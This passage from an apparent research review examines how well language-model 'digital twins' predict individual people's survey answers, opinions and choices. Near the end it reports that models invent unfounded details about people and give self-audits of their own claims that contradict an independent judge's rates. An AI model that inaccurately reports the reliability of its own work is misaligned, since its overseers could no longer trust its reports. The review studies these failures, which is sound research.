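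Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, meaning they knew more and reasoned better than the people they represented. Toubia and colleagues had already found examples of this. When they asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of people. In another question, a flu kills 10% of those who catch it and the vaccine kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did.

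Testing twins on published experiments can hide this problem. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic version. A newer model may therefore reproduce more human errors without simulating the individuals any better. In Zhang and Ma's tests, twins reproduced 5 to 11 of 16 known effects, depending on the model.

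### How much of an answer belongs to the person

Low correlations could mean that the twins miss something stable about people, or that the answers contain a lot of chance variation that nothing could predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these explanations by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose the man who rated the four-day week 3, when the average was 4.5, generally gives ratings 0.2 points higher than other people do. That 0.2 is his person signal. His particular dislike of the four-day week lowers his rating by 1.5, which is his person-by-item signal. The remaining −0.2 is noise, such as the effect of a bad mood that day. His rating is therefore 4.5 + 0.2 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 3.

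Repeated answers from many people can be used to estimate how much of the variation in their answers is opinion and how much is noise, which a single answer from each person doesn't allow. Ahn and colleagues used 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They subtracted each question's mean from the answers to it and examined the remaining variance, which measures how much people's answers differed from the average.

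Noise accounted for 38.8% of this variance. The other 61.2% was stable, so the twins had plenty to predict. Only 6.4 percentage points of the stable part came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, and the other 54.8 were specific to the question. A simulation therefore needs information about this man's views on working time to predict his answer, and a description of his general character will help little.

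The twins recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so much of it is predictable with the right information.

Ahn and colleagues also score the predictions with de-meaned R². For each person and question, they subtract the average human answer to that question from both the real answer and the prediction, then square the correlation between these differences. A prediction that is the same for everyone gets no credit, and a perfect predictor of the stable part of people's answers would score 61.2%. The Twin-2K-500 twins scored 5.28%. A participant's own earlier answer, which also contains noise, would score about 37% (the square of the retest correlation, 0.612).

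In the 19 studies, the twins scored 4.44%, which is small but real. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each twin's predictions to another participant in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times, the score never exceeded 0.036%.

In the same analysis, Ahn and colleagues rebuilt the accuracy test behind the 88% headline and compared the twins with the item mean, an average estimated from other participants' answers. The item mean reached 92.6% of the retest ceiling, while the twins reached 89.0%. The item mean was also more accurate in the 19 studies, an American election survey, and a collection of social science experiments. Its lead ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 points across the four datasets. Someone who wanted to predict a participant's answer as closely as possible would have done better with the average than with the twin.

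This comparison favours the item mean in one respect, because researchers can calculate an average only after real people have answered the question, and people usually build simulations because nobody has asked it yet. A model that can estimate the average answer to a new question may be valuable to a pollster, but it offers little to someone who wants to know what one particular person thinks.

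When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71, so much of the new variety did not correspond to differences between the actual people. A researcher who checked only whether the simulated sample was as diverse as the real one would have seen an improvement.

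Averages can hide the same weakness when the record is ordinary writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, averaged 0.47 without seeing any posts. People in this group tended to be very open, so a high guess was usually close. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter but about 1.1 for the least open. All four models were old by late 2026, and three were small, so a current model might make smaller errors. It would still need to be tested without the posts to show that it had learned anything from them.

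### Why the optimists and the pessimists can both be right

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared on the same measure. Toubia and colleagues reported accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested, and any prediction near the average scores high on that measure. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people, which predicting the average for everyone cannot raise. Digital twins that mostly give the average answer and adjust it slightly for the individual will do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

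The optimists' best reply is Park and colleagues' current study, because its result does not depend on a lenient measure. Simulations built from its combined record were 13.5 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer, whereas the Twin-2K-500 twins did worse than predicting each question's average answer. Park and colleagues also repeated some of the pessimists' tests. Simulations given demographic details agreed with the model's generic answers 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, as Peng and colleagues would have predicted. When simulations were given the interview and survey answers, agreement with the generic answers fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%.

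Park and colleagues also compared simulated and real samples on eight measures, and found that the combined record removed a median of 53.5% of the distortion seen in simulations built from demographic details. The spread of answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%. Gaps in accuracy by education and income narrowed, but the gap by religious attendance grew. Hyper-rationality in the money games did not improve. Simulations still exaggerated the effects of experiments by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2, so a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit far too few people.

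A newer model probably explains only part of this success. The interview simulations in the current version reach 87% of the retest ceiling, close to the 85% reported in 2024 with an older model, although the two analyses differ in other ways. Given only demographic details, the same new model did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

How closely the record relates to the questions seems to matter more. The GSS mostly asks about subjects that people discuss when they describe their lives and their views of society, and the survey part of the record contains the participant's answers to other GSS questions. In the 19 studies, by contrast, a participant's record of personality scores and logic puzzles often had no obvious connection to the question. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast in Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for government policies, the twins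 recovered person-by-item signal amounting to 13.4 percentage points of the variance. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered only 0.4 points, even though people's answers to those questions were nearly as stable. Zhang and Ma likewise found that twins given only the material most relevant to personality predicted personality about as well as twins given the full record.

These comparisons don't show whether the records lacked the necessary information or the models failed to use it, and there is some evidence of both. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of the Twin-2K-500 records, a simple statistical model that could learn from other participants' answers to the same question reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35%, against 5.28% for the language model. Those extra answers may explain its advantage, but the information was evidently in the records. In Park and colleagues' study, a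 conventional model that could also learn from other participants' answers scored 72.6% on the GSS, and the language model scored 72.8% without them. Richer and more relevant material may therefore let a language model do as well without surveying other people.

The optimistic result calls for some caution. Four of Park's team have a stake in Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have not publicly released the interviews, to protect participants' privacy, which makes independent checks harder. The strongest results also come from one survey in one country. Nobody in these studies asked the people with two-hour interviews the new questions from the 19 studies, which would be the most direct test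 of whether a rich record helps with questions unlike anything in it.

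## How accuracy changes on subjects the person never discussed

Some questions a person never discussed are closely related to things they did discuss. The receptionist never mentioned the four-day week, but she talked about her shifts and her children, which are clearly relevant to it. She may have said nothing relevant to whether her town should install surveillance cameras. Most of the tests in the last section used questions closely related to the record, because researchers usually hide a few questions from a long survey and leave similar ones in place.

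Accuracy generally falls as questions get further from the record. How far it falls depends partly on what the person has said about related subjects and on whether anybody else has answered the question.

### Questions nobody has answered

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, measured how much other people's answers matter. They used the GSS, the American survey from Park and colleagues' main test, with 68,846 people and 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021, and reduced every answer to agree or disagree. Their system doesn't role-play anyone. It calculates a probability:

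P(agree) = f(question, respondent, year)

The system represents the question, the respondent and the year each as a list of 50 numbers. The question's numbers come from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, which processes the wording so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The numbers for each respondent and each year start random, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the known answers. As a result, people who answer alike end up with similar numbers. The system then multiplies the lists together in several steps, so the effect of a question can depend on who is answering and when.

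Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the data at a time and predicted it from the rest. They first hid individual answers, then all the answers to a question in a particular year, and finally all the answers to a question in every year.

| What the system had to predict | AUC | Public averages predicted to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual missing answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| A question missing for one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
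| A question missing for every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

AUC is the probability that the system rated "agree" as more likely for a randomly chosen "agree" answer than for a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Removing one year's answers to a question made little difference to the accuracy of individual predictions, because the system could still learn from people who answered it in other years. When nobody's answers to the question were available, individual predictions became much worse, and even the system's estimate of the public average was usually off by more than 5 points.

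When Kim and Lee gave each respondent somebody else's numbers, AUC for questions missing for one year fell from 0.857 to 0.720, still higher than the 0.701 for questions missing in every year. So predictions were better with the public's answers to a question and the wrong respondent's numbers than with the right respondent's numbers and nobody's answers to the question. AUC favors this result because it compares pairs of answers that can come from different questions, so it helps to know which opinions are popular. But the item-mean analysis in the last section would also lead us to expect it.

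GPT-4o, a bigger model than Kim and Lee's, did not clearly do better. Given a respondent's demographic details and ten of their other answers, it was right on 70.3% of the never-asked questions, against 67.2% for Kim and Lee's system, but it was slightly behind on another measure. GPT-4o also had an unrealistic advantage, because the ten answers were to the questions most closely correlated with the one it had to predict. Researchers could not calculate those correlations for a question that had truly never been asked.

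Some of these results are more encouraging for simulations of the dead. The GSS interviews new people in each round, so when the system fills in a 1990 answer to a question introduced in 2008, it estimates what people interviewed in 1990 would have said. Its AUC on such questions was 0.842. If the father had once taken part in such a survey, a similar system could use answers that other people gave after his death to estimate what he would have said about the four-day week when he was surveyed. The estimate would not show what he would think after reading about the recent trials.

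### An interview about something else

A simulation of one person usually has no table of other people's answers to learn from, and its record may cover a different subject from the question. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 1,742 items, drawn from questionnaires and chatbot interviews that 54 people completed on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where).

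Of these, 356 are about current beliefs. One asks whether a participant thinks that more accurate and reliable technology makes people more or less supportive of surveillance cameras. The other 1,386 are about how beliefs change. A participant reads, for example, that the cameras' operators would keep footage for only two days and check it only after a problem. They then rate their support from 1 to 10 and the importance of several reasons from 1 to 5. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points of the participant's rating on the 10-point scale, or within one point on the 5-point scale.

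In the most informative test, the model had to predict a participant's views on one topic from the same participant's interview about another.

| What the prediction used | Current beliefs | Changes in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the participant's interview on the same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% |
| GPT-4o with the participant's interview on another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% |
| GPT-4o with someone else's interview on the same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% |
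| GPT-4o with demographic details only | 58.49% | 39.83% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 65.77% | 58.18% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 84.84% | 85.66% |

When GPT-4o predicted people's current beliefs, an interview on a different topic was no more useful than demographic details. When it predicted changes in belief, an interview on a different topic improved on demographic details by about a fifth as much as an interview on the same topic did. In both cases, GPT-4o would have been right more often if it had given everyone the most common answer.

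Qwen2.5-32B, the only other model in the swap test, fell from 77.17% to 55.76% on current beliefs and from 58.96% to 33.13% on changes. It did better with a stranger's interview on the right topic than with the participant's own interview on the wrong one.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match questions to related remarks within a topic and do not capture how a particular person reasons. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) gives this some support. It compares three language models with a crude type of prediction that repeats the person's answer to the most similarly worded question. On two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles, the models were mostly more accurate, but their accuracy fell as they received fewer of a person's answers, and in one survey it fell to the level of the crude method.

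The swap result may also have occurred because an interview about zoning contains little evidence about someone's views on healthcare. The retest scores, which come from only 13 people, show that participants' answers were fairly stable, but not that anyone could have predicted them from an interview on a different topic. Li and colleagues did not report how well a human reader would have done. Both models in the swap test were old by late 2026, so a current one might carry more over from one topic to another. Whichever explanation is right, a builder should not assume that a long record on one subject will support answers on another.

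### Why changes of mind are harder to predict

Even with an interview on the right topic, models predicted participants' changes in belief much less accurately than participants reproduced their own answers about those changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the newer models that Li and colleagues tried, reached 68.61%. Participants were about as consistent on these items as on items about their current beliefs, so random variation in their answers can't explain the gap.

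The models' main difficulty was predicting that a view would change at all, and they tended to keep people's opinions the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 49.36% on whether a participant's view would change and 88.89% on the direction of the change. The participants' own retest scores were 80.00% and 96.67%.

Longer interviews did little to correct this. When the model received the whole interview instead of five questions and answers, accuracy on current beliefs rose by about five points, though with wide uncertainty, and accuracy on changes moved by at most one point. In two of the three topics, more text made a model more confident in its wrong predictions.

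An ordinary interview records what someone thinks and some of their reasons, but seldom what would change their mind. Suppose the executive wrote in her memos that customers need someone available on Fridays. The record contains her objection to a four-day week, but it doesn't show whether a good rota would satisfy her or whether she would then find another objection. This seriously limits anyone who wants her considered answer, which depends on how she would respond to new arguments and figures.

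### Subjects that carry over

Accuracy does not always fall much when the subject changes. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) describes simulations built only from people's posts about AI on Hacker News, a technology forum. The simulations still predicted the same people's privacy concerns well in discussions of online shopping and healthcare, although the test used only 50 comments on each subject. These people's attitudes to privacy, already evident in their posts about AI, carried over to the new subjects. Going from zoning to healthcare is a bigger step because a person's views on the two may not share an underlying attitude.

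The loss also depends on which part of someone's life is missing. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests personal AI agents on long records of people's daily lives, and in one experiment it removes a single area of life from the record before asking about it. Removing leisure lowered accuracy on leisure questions by 10.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model. The drop was 6.8 to 10.8 points for work and study, but less than two for daily routine. Presumably a model can use someone's job and commute to infer when they get up, but not whether they spend Saturdays hiking or playing chess. The models included GPT-5 and Gemma 4, so the problem also affects newer models than those in the topic-swap test.

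Facts about a person's immediate surroundings are especially hard to infer. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that predictions for new questions were close when general patterns or related information about the respondent could settle the answer. The largest errors were on questions that depended on local conditions, such as whether people know their neighbours by name. The simulations could predict most travel habits, but not whether someone had opened a window on a particular day. A simulation of the father might therefore make a reasonable guess about how he usually got to work but have no basis for saying whether he got on with the family next door.

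### Longer records

One remedy is to collect more data about each person. *Synthetic Personalities* tested this with 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Three language models received between 38 and 766 of each person's answers and predicted 183 others. Giving the models the full record instead of just demographic details raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points and the correlation across people by 0.22. The best results were an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59, about three times the correlation that Peng and colleagues found in their 19 new studies.

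Most of the improvement came from the middle half of the added questions. The last quarter raised the correlation by less than 0.01 on average. Starting with the questions that best distinguished one person from another made no detectable difference compared with adding questions at random.

Extra data helped most where a generic answer would have been wrong. One model's accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest to answer without information about the person, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest third.

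These results apply to questions close to the record. The researchers divided the survey's questions at random, so when a question about someone's job or home was hidden, the record usually contained answers to others on the same subject. Adding hundreds of answers about employment and housing might improve accuracy much less on a question about surveillance cameras.

Stricter tests can also include related material. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) proposes keeping the questions in the record entirely separate from the questions to predict. But it also lists related "anchor" questions in the record for its targets, and the prompt includes the population's overall answers. This is a good test of whether a model can connect related opinions, but it doesn't show what happens when the record contains none.

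### Better interviews

A good interviewer might get more useful material in the same time. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, randomly assigned homeowners to one of two interviews about replacing windows and doors. In one, an AI interviewer asked follow-up questions based on each participant's answers. In the other, participants recorded answers to fixed questions on the same subjects. The researchers built digital twins from both sets of interviews and had them predict participants' reactions to real adverts that the interviews had not mentioned.

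The AI interviewer drew out an average of 952 words, against 609 with the fixed questions, and covered more themes. The twins' accuracy on the adverts was still almost the same, at 0.743 with the adaptive interviews and 0.742 with the fixed questions. With only demographic details, it was 0.731 and 0.726 respectively.

An answer to a similar question did help. When Deng and colleagues added a participant's reaction to one advert to the record, accuracy on the other advert of the same type rose from 0.743 to 0.787. That gain was more than three times the gain from adding the interview and several questionnaires about shopping attitudes to demographic details. It was probably partly because the reaction showed the twin how generously the person tends to rate. The same approach didn't clearly help when participants ranked marketing claims, where knowing that someone rates generously doesn't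 help predict the order.

The errors fit this explanation. Predictions were better when a participant's stated reasons for a reaction could be traced to the interview, and when the twin reasoned as the participant did. Twins tended to analyse an advert, whereas people reacted to what they saw. Even when the twin received the participant's own explanation of a reaction, accuracy on the ratings was only 0.815.

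For the executive's chatbot, this suggests asking her a few questions like those employees are likely to ask, rather than interviewing her longer about her career. Her views on compressed hours or unpaid Fridays would be a better guide to the four-day week than another hour on how she built the company. The daughter can't collect new answers this way, and a simulation built from a fixed archive can't obtain them by itself.

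### Reorganising the record

A cheaper option is to present the existing record differently. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each person's survey answers as a profile with sections on background (who the person is and what they know and believe), decision procedure (how they make choices) and evaluation (what they value). In a test with 100 people from Twin-2K-500, two small models were more accurate with the profiles than with the raw answers, by 1.27 and 1.19 points.

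Most of the benefit came from the evaluation part of the profile, and most of it was on questions about whether to buy a product at a given price. That part included the person's earlier answers about what they would pay, so the profile may have helped mainly by making closely related evidence easier to use. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, the pricing questions no longer made up a third of the score, and only one model's overall gain was still distinguishable from chance.

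Rewriting the record can also lower accuracy. When the German study used the full record, every model was more accurate with raw questions and answers than with a prose summary, by up to 9.8 points. One participant had chosen "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary said only that she does not react annoyed, which loses the strength of her answer. Builders should therefore test a profile against the raw record before replacing it, though no format can supply an opinion that the record gives no hint of.

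### Correcting a simulation with other people's answers

In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make inaccurate twins more useful by using many of them at once. Their method needs a group of people who have all answered a set of reference questions, and a twin of each person. The twins answer the reference questions and the new question, which no human has answered.

In the version that worked best on film ratings, the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of their own answers to the reference questions:

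prediction = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x₁ to xₘ are the person's answers, each measured by how far it lies above or below the average for that question. The method chooses the weights β₁ to βₘ that best predict the twins' answers to the new question from their answers to the reference questions, with a penalty for large weights to avoid fitting accidental patterns.

Suppose the new question is about the four-day week. Among the twins, willingness to trade pay for free time gets a weight of 0.6, and the belief that employers should set working hours gets −0.3. The man in the opinion survey is one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of answers) above average on the first and half a standard deviation below average on the second. His prediction is 0.6 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.75, so he probably favours the four-day week more than most people do. His own twin's opinion of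 it affects the prediction only as one of the many used to find the weights.

Fan and colleagues tried this on ratings of 250 films by 500 people. They held out one film at a time and used the others as reference questions. The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Adding each person's other ratings to the prompt raised this to 0.406, but using the same ratings in the weighted sum raised it to 0.516, so the language model evidently made poor use of the ratings in its prompt.

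The method can work even if individual twins are often wrong, as long as opinions correlate among the twins as they do among people. If twins who value free time nearly always support a four-day week, but real people who value free time are divided, the method will reproduce the twins' error. Nobody can check this for the new question until some people answer it. Film ratings are also a favourable case, since every reference question is the same kind as the new one.

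A researcher may already have everything the method needs for the man in the survey. The executive would have to answer a set of questions that many other people and their twins had also answered. The father can't answer them, and a few sentences from his daughter can't replace his answers. Even where the correction is possible, it produces only a number, so a chatbot would still have to invent the reasons for the opinion.

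### Results from near to far

The table below runs roughly from questions near the record to questions far from it. The order across studies is a judgement, because no one has applied a single measure of distance to all of them. The scores also use different measures, and an AUC of 0.701 does not mean 70.1% of predictions were right. The German panel study and Deng and colleagues both give partial credit for near misses, while Li and colleagues count only exact matches on current beliefs, so 74.3% in one row and 74.66% in another are not equivalent. Each result is best compared with the figure beside it or with another row from the same study.

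| What was available for the prediction | Study | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's answers to the same question, including in the same year | Kim and Lee | AUC 0.868 | 0.5 for guessing |
| Other people's answers to the same question in other years | Kim and Lee | AUC 0.862 | 0.5 for guessing |
| The person's answers to hundreds of other questions from the same broad survey | *Synthetic Personalities* | Accuracy 76.2% (Qwen 3) | 65–66% with no personal information |
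| The person's interview on the same topic | Li and colleagues | 74.66% correct on current beliefs | 58.49% with demographic details |
| The person's interview about the product, but not the advert | Deng and colleagues | Accuracy 74.3% | 73.1% with demographic details |
| A long survey, often with no obvious connection to the new question | Peng and colleagues | Correlation 0.20 | 0.15 with demographic details |
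| The person's other answers, but nobody's answers to the question | Kim and Lee | AUC 0.701 | 0.5 for guessing |
| The person's interview on a different topic | Li and colleagues | 58.56% correct on current beliefs | 58.49% with demographic details |

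## Deciding whether the record and the model's confidence support an answer

Researchers can score a simulation by comparing its answer with the person's real one. When an employee asks the executive's chatbot something new, no real answer is available, so the chatbot's builder needs a way to judge beforehand whether a reply would have any basis. The builder can examine the record, the model's confidence, or both.

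### Five grades of support

The record can support an answer to five different degrees. A person, or a second model, can grade a question as follows:

1. Write down the answers that the person might plausibly give.
2. Search the whole record for passages that would change a careful reader's estimate of how likely at least one of those answers is. Copy them out word for word, with their dates. If there are none, the grade is *nothing relevant*.
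3. Check whether the passages lead to incompatible answers, and whether anything has happened since that could have changed the person's mind. If so, the grade is *contradictory or out of date*.
4. If a passage answers the question outright, the grade is *stated*.
5. Otherwise, ask whether someone could sincerely have said all this and still have given a different answer. If they would have to contradict themselves, the grade is *closely implied*. If they could do it easily, the grade is *related disposition only*.

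Suppose the executive's record has just five entries on how people work:

| Source | What she said |
|---|---|
| Memo, January 2021 | "Everyone should be in the office on Mondays." |
| Email, May 2023 | "Teams can choose their own hours, as long as someone answers customers' calls from nine to five, Monday to Friday." |
| Staff meeting, September 2024 | "After five years here, anyone can take two months' unpaid leave." |
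| Speech, March 2025 | "I judge people by results, not hours." |
| Podcast, November 2025 | "Fixed office days waste everybody's time." |

An employee asks how long she must work for her employer before she can take unpaid leave. The answer, five years, is in the record, so this question isn't beyond it. But a builder has to be able to tell such questions from those whose answers aren't in the record.

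The support team, the only people answering customers' calls, ask whether they can all take Fridays off. The executive has never dealt with that request, but agreeing to it would contradict her email, so the email closely implies that she would refuse.

The record contains no view from her on a four-day week at full pay, only a related tendency to judge people by results. That might well lead her to support the idea, and a rota would keep the phones covered. But she might also think it too expensive, or expect people who finish early to take on more work, and neither view would contradict anything she has said.

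Nothing in the five entries is relevant to whether the company should match employees' gifts to charity. The memo and the podcast contradict each other on whether staff should still come in on Mondays. The podcast is more recent, but she may have been talking about companies in general there, and she never withdrew the memo.

A grade can change even if the record doesn't. If another company bought hers last summer and brought in its own leave policy, her answer about unpaid leave would be out of date. The check on dates comes before the check for a direct answer so that the chatbot doesn't keep repeating her clearest statements after they stop being true.

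Since retrieval can miss a relevant remark, the search should run several times with different wording before anyone settles on the grade *nothing relevant*.

Careful people will also disagree about the last step. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the closely related judgement of what someone would need to know about a person to predict a choice. For each of 300 questions from the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*, annotators listed up to five missing facts about the character that would most affect the answer. On average, only 59% of an annotator's list overlapped with the others'. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement to the annotators' own lives. For instance, people in different financial circumstances may disagree about whether a character's finances matter to a purchase.

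Making such a list is still a good way to check a grade. To predict the executive's answer on the four-day week, a colleague would want to know how much she worries about cost and whether she believes staff could do the same work in four days. None of her five entries covers either point, which supports the lower grade.

### A one-hour interview and 25 dilemmas

Real interviews rarely reach the higher grades when the question is a difficult choice. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had 46 adults type answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour. The interviewer asked each person ten open questions on subjects such as fears, coping with stress and conflicts between values, and then three to five follow-ups based on their replies. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, including one about a friend who keeps cancelling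 plans, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole interview | 0.400 |
| The ten main answers only | 0.395 |
| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |

The interview made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage over no information runs from −2.4 to +4.1 percentage points, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is very unlikely. Tailoring the follow-up questions to each participant didn't help either. Among the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-ups, accuracy was 0.402 with the tailored questions and 0.394 with the fixed ones.

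The transcripts did contain information about the participants. GPT-5 also had two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular but scientifically contested personality classification. Adding the follow-up answers raised its success rate from 32.6% to 54.3%. Su, Liu and Hu conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions.

Park and colleagues' interviews did improve predictions, but those interviews lasted twice as long and covered topics closer to the survey questions. Someone facing a dilemma has to choose among several reasonable actions, and few people explain which they would choose unless an interviewer asks about a similar situation.

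### Two audits of the transcripts

To find out why the interviews had not helped, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the transcripts twice, using the 17 dilemmas with ordinary multiple-choice answers.

In the informed audit, Claude saw the transcript, the participant's real answer, and GPT-5's prediction and reasoning. For each of GPT-5's 453 errors, Claude first decided whether anything in the transcript distinguished the participant's choice from the other options. It found nothing in 85% of cases. GPT-5 had failed to cite the relevant passage in 3.8% of cases, missed a pattern spread across several answers in 4.4%, and drawn the wrong conclusion from a suitable passage in 6.8%. If the audit is right, better searching and reasoning could have prevented at most about 15% of the errors.

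An auditor who knows the answer can easily see evidence for it. Claude found relevant evidence behind 63% of a sample of correct predictions, but only 15% of the wrong ones. The researchers therefore added a blind audit, in which Claude saw only the transcript and the question. It graded the evidence for all 782 combinations of participant and dilemma on a scale similar to the five grades, but with no grade for contradictory or outdated material.

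| Evidence in the transcript | Cases | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 378 | 0.410 |
| An indirect disposition | 287 | 0.422 |
| A clearly applicable value or habit | 108 | 0.454 |
| An explicit statement about that kind of situation | 9 | 0.444 |

An hour of conversation produced an explicit statement in only 9 of 782 cases. Accuracy was slightly higher where there was some evidence, but the difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5 did slightly better on the same cases even without the transcript. The 0.444 in the bottom row is four correct predictions out of nine, which is too few cases to show whether explicit statements help.

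The related evidence predicted participants' answers poorly. In cases where the blind auditor found some, the option it would have chosen based on the transcript matched the participant's answer 35% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the most common answer.

One reason is that people describe themselves in general terms, and a general description fits several choices. For example, a participant might tell the interviewer that loyalty matters most to her. A reader would expect her to talk things through with the friend who keeps cancelling, but she may feel that the friend has been disloyal and stop inviting him. GPT-5 made this sort of error on that dilemma, predicting that participants would talk and repair the friendship where they chose to withdraw or set a limit.

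Another reason is that evidence tended to appear where participants answered as most people do. The most common answer was right in 48.3% of the cases with evidence and 37.0% of those without. A reader who followed a hint in the transcript therefore often replaced a fairly good guess with a worse one. Builders shouldn't treat a related disposition as partial support for an answer.

The 85% figure should be read with some caution. It includes transcripts with misleading evidence as well as transcripts with nothing relevant in them, because the auditor had to record that there was no deciding evidence if a passage supported GPT-5's wrong answer at least as strongly as the participant's real one. No human checked the verdicts. A second auditor, a model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, agreed with Claude on about 91% of the error labels and attributed even more of the errors, 90.5%, to missing evidence.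 But the two models may well make the same mistakes, and OpenAI also made GPT-5, whose predictions they were auditing.

The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it through campus networks and online media. They adapted the dilemmas from published experiments, so the results may not extend to everyday choices such as what to buy.

Interviewers may also have had less to discover than the audits imply, because some participants may have had no settled policy. The dilemmas included five pairs that posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same side in only 32.6% of them. This evidence is limited, however. The scoring was strict, because some options had no counterpart in the other question, and the study did not test whether participants would answer an identical dilemma the same way twice.

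### What models add to three facts

Models often add details of their own when the evidence runs out. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured this with MirageBench, a test with 150 invented people. Each person has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model is given only three facts. For one person, the facts are that he is a software engineer, he went rock climbing last weekend, and his cat knocked over his coffee. The model then carries out six tasks for him, such as writing his dating profile or describing his home.

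Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke each response into separate claims about the person and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the person said | He enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | Someone who spent all night watching anime might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the person belongs to | A software engineer's home is modern and functional |
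| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | He wants a partner who shares his passion for adventure |

Stereotypes and fabrications count as over-inference, even when true, because the model had no evidence for them. Grounded claims correspond to the grade *stated*. Reasonable claims are close to *closely implied*, but the class also includes weaker inferences. A single late night is compatible with going to bed at ten the rest of the week, so under the five grades, the inference that someone is a night owl would only be a *related disposition*.

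All 12 models over-inferred, in 35% to 49% of their claims. GPT-5.5's rate was 38.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, at 35.1%. Only about a quarter of all claims restated something the person had said. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's decisions, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

These rates don't apply directly to a simulation built from a long interview, because the models had only three facts to work from and some of the tasks practically required invention. The rate was 27.0% when models chose a birthday present, which they could base on a hobby, but 57.8% when they described a home they knew nothing about. A letter of recommendation needs achievements, so the models made some up. The simulation of the dead father is similar, though, because it has only a few sentences to go on.

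Invented details can also get into the record. In a small pilot with two of the invented people, models kept notes on the person over eight rounds of conversation. By the end, GPT-5.5's notes held an average of 125 inferred attributes. The model had recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one person and kept that entry after the person described visiting a big city for the first time. Sun and colleagues saw no model withdraw an inference because the person later contradicted it, although they had told the models to keep old entries unless they were contradicted.

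They recommend labelling every entry as stated, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence. In a simulation, the labels matter each time someone grades a new question, because without them a guess the model made months earlier looks like something the person said.

### Asking the model to check itself

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model could audit its own claims, which would be an easy safeguard. After each task, the model sorted them into the same four classes.

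The models' own reports of over-inference were useless for choosing between them. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0%, but had the highest according to the judge, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, but the judge put it at 43.1%. Across the 12 models, lower self-reported rates tended to go with higher rates from the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the true correlation is very uncertain, and the confidence interval just includes zero. The reports seem mostly to measure how strictly each model labels its own work.

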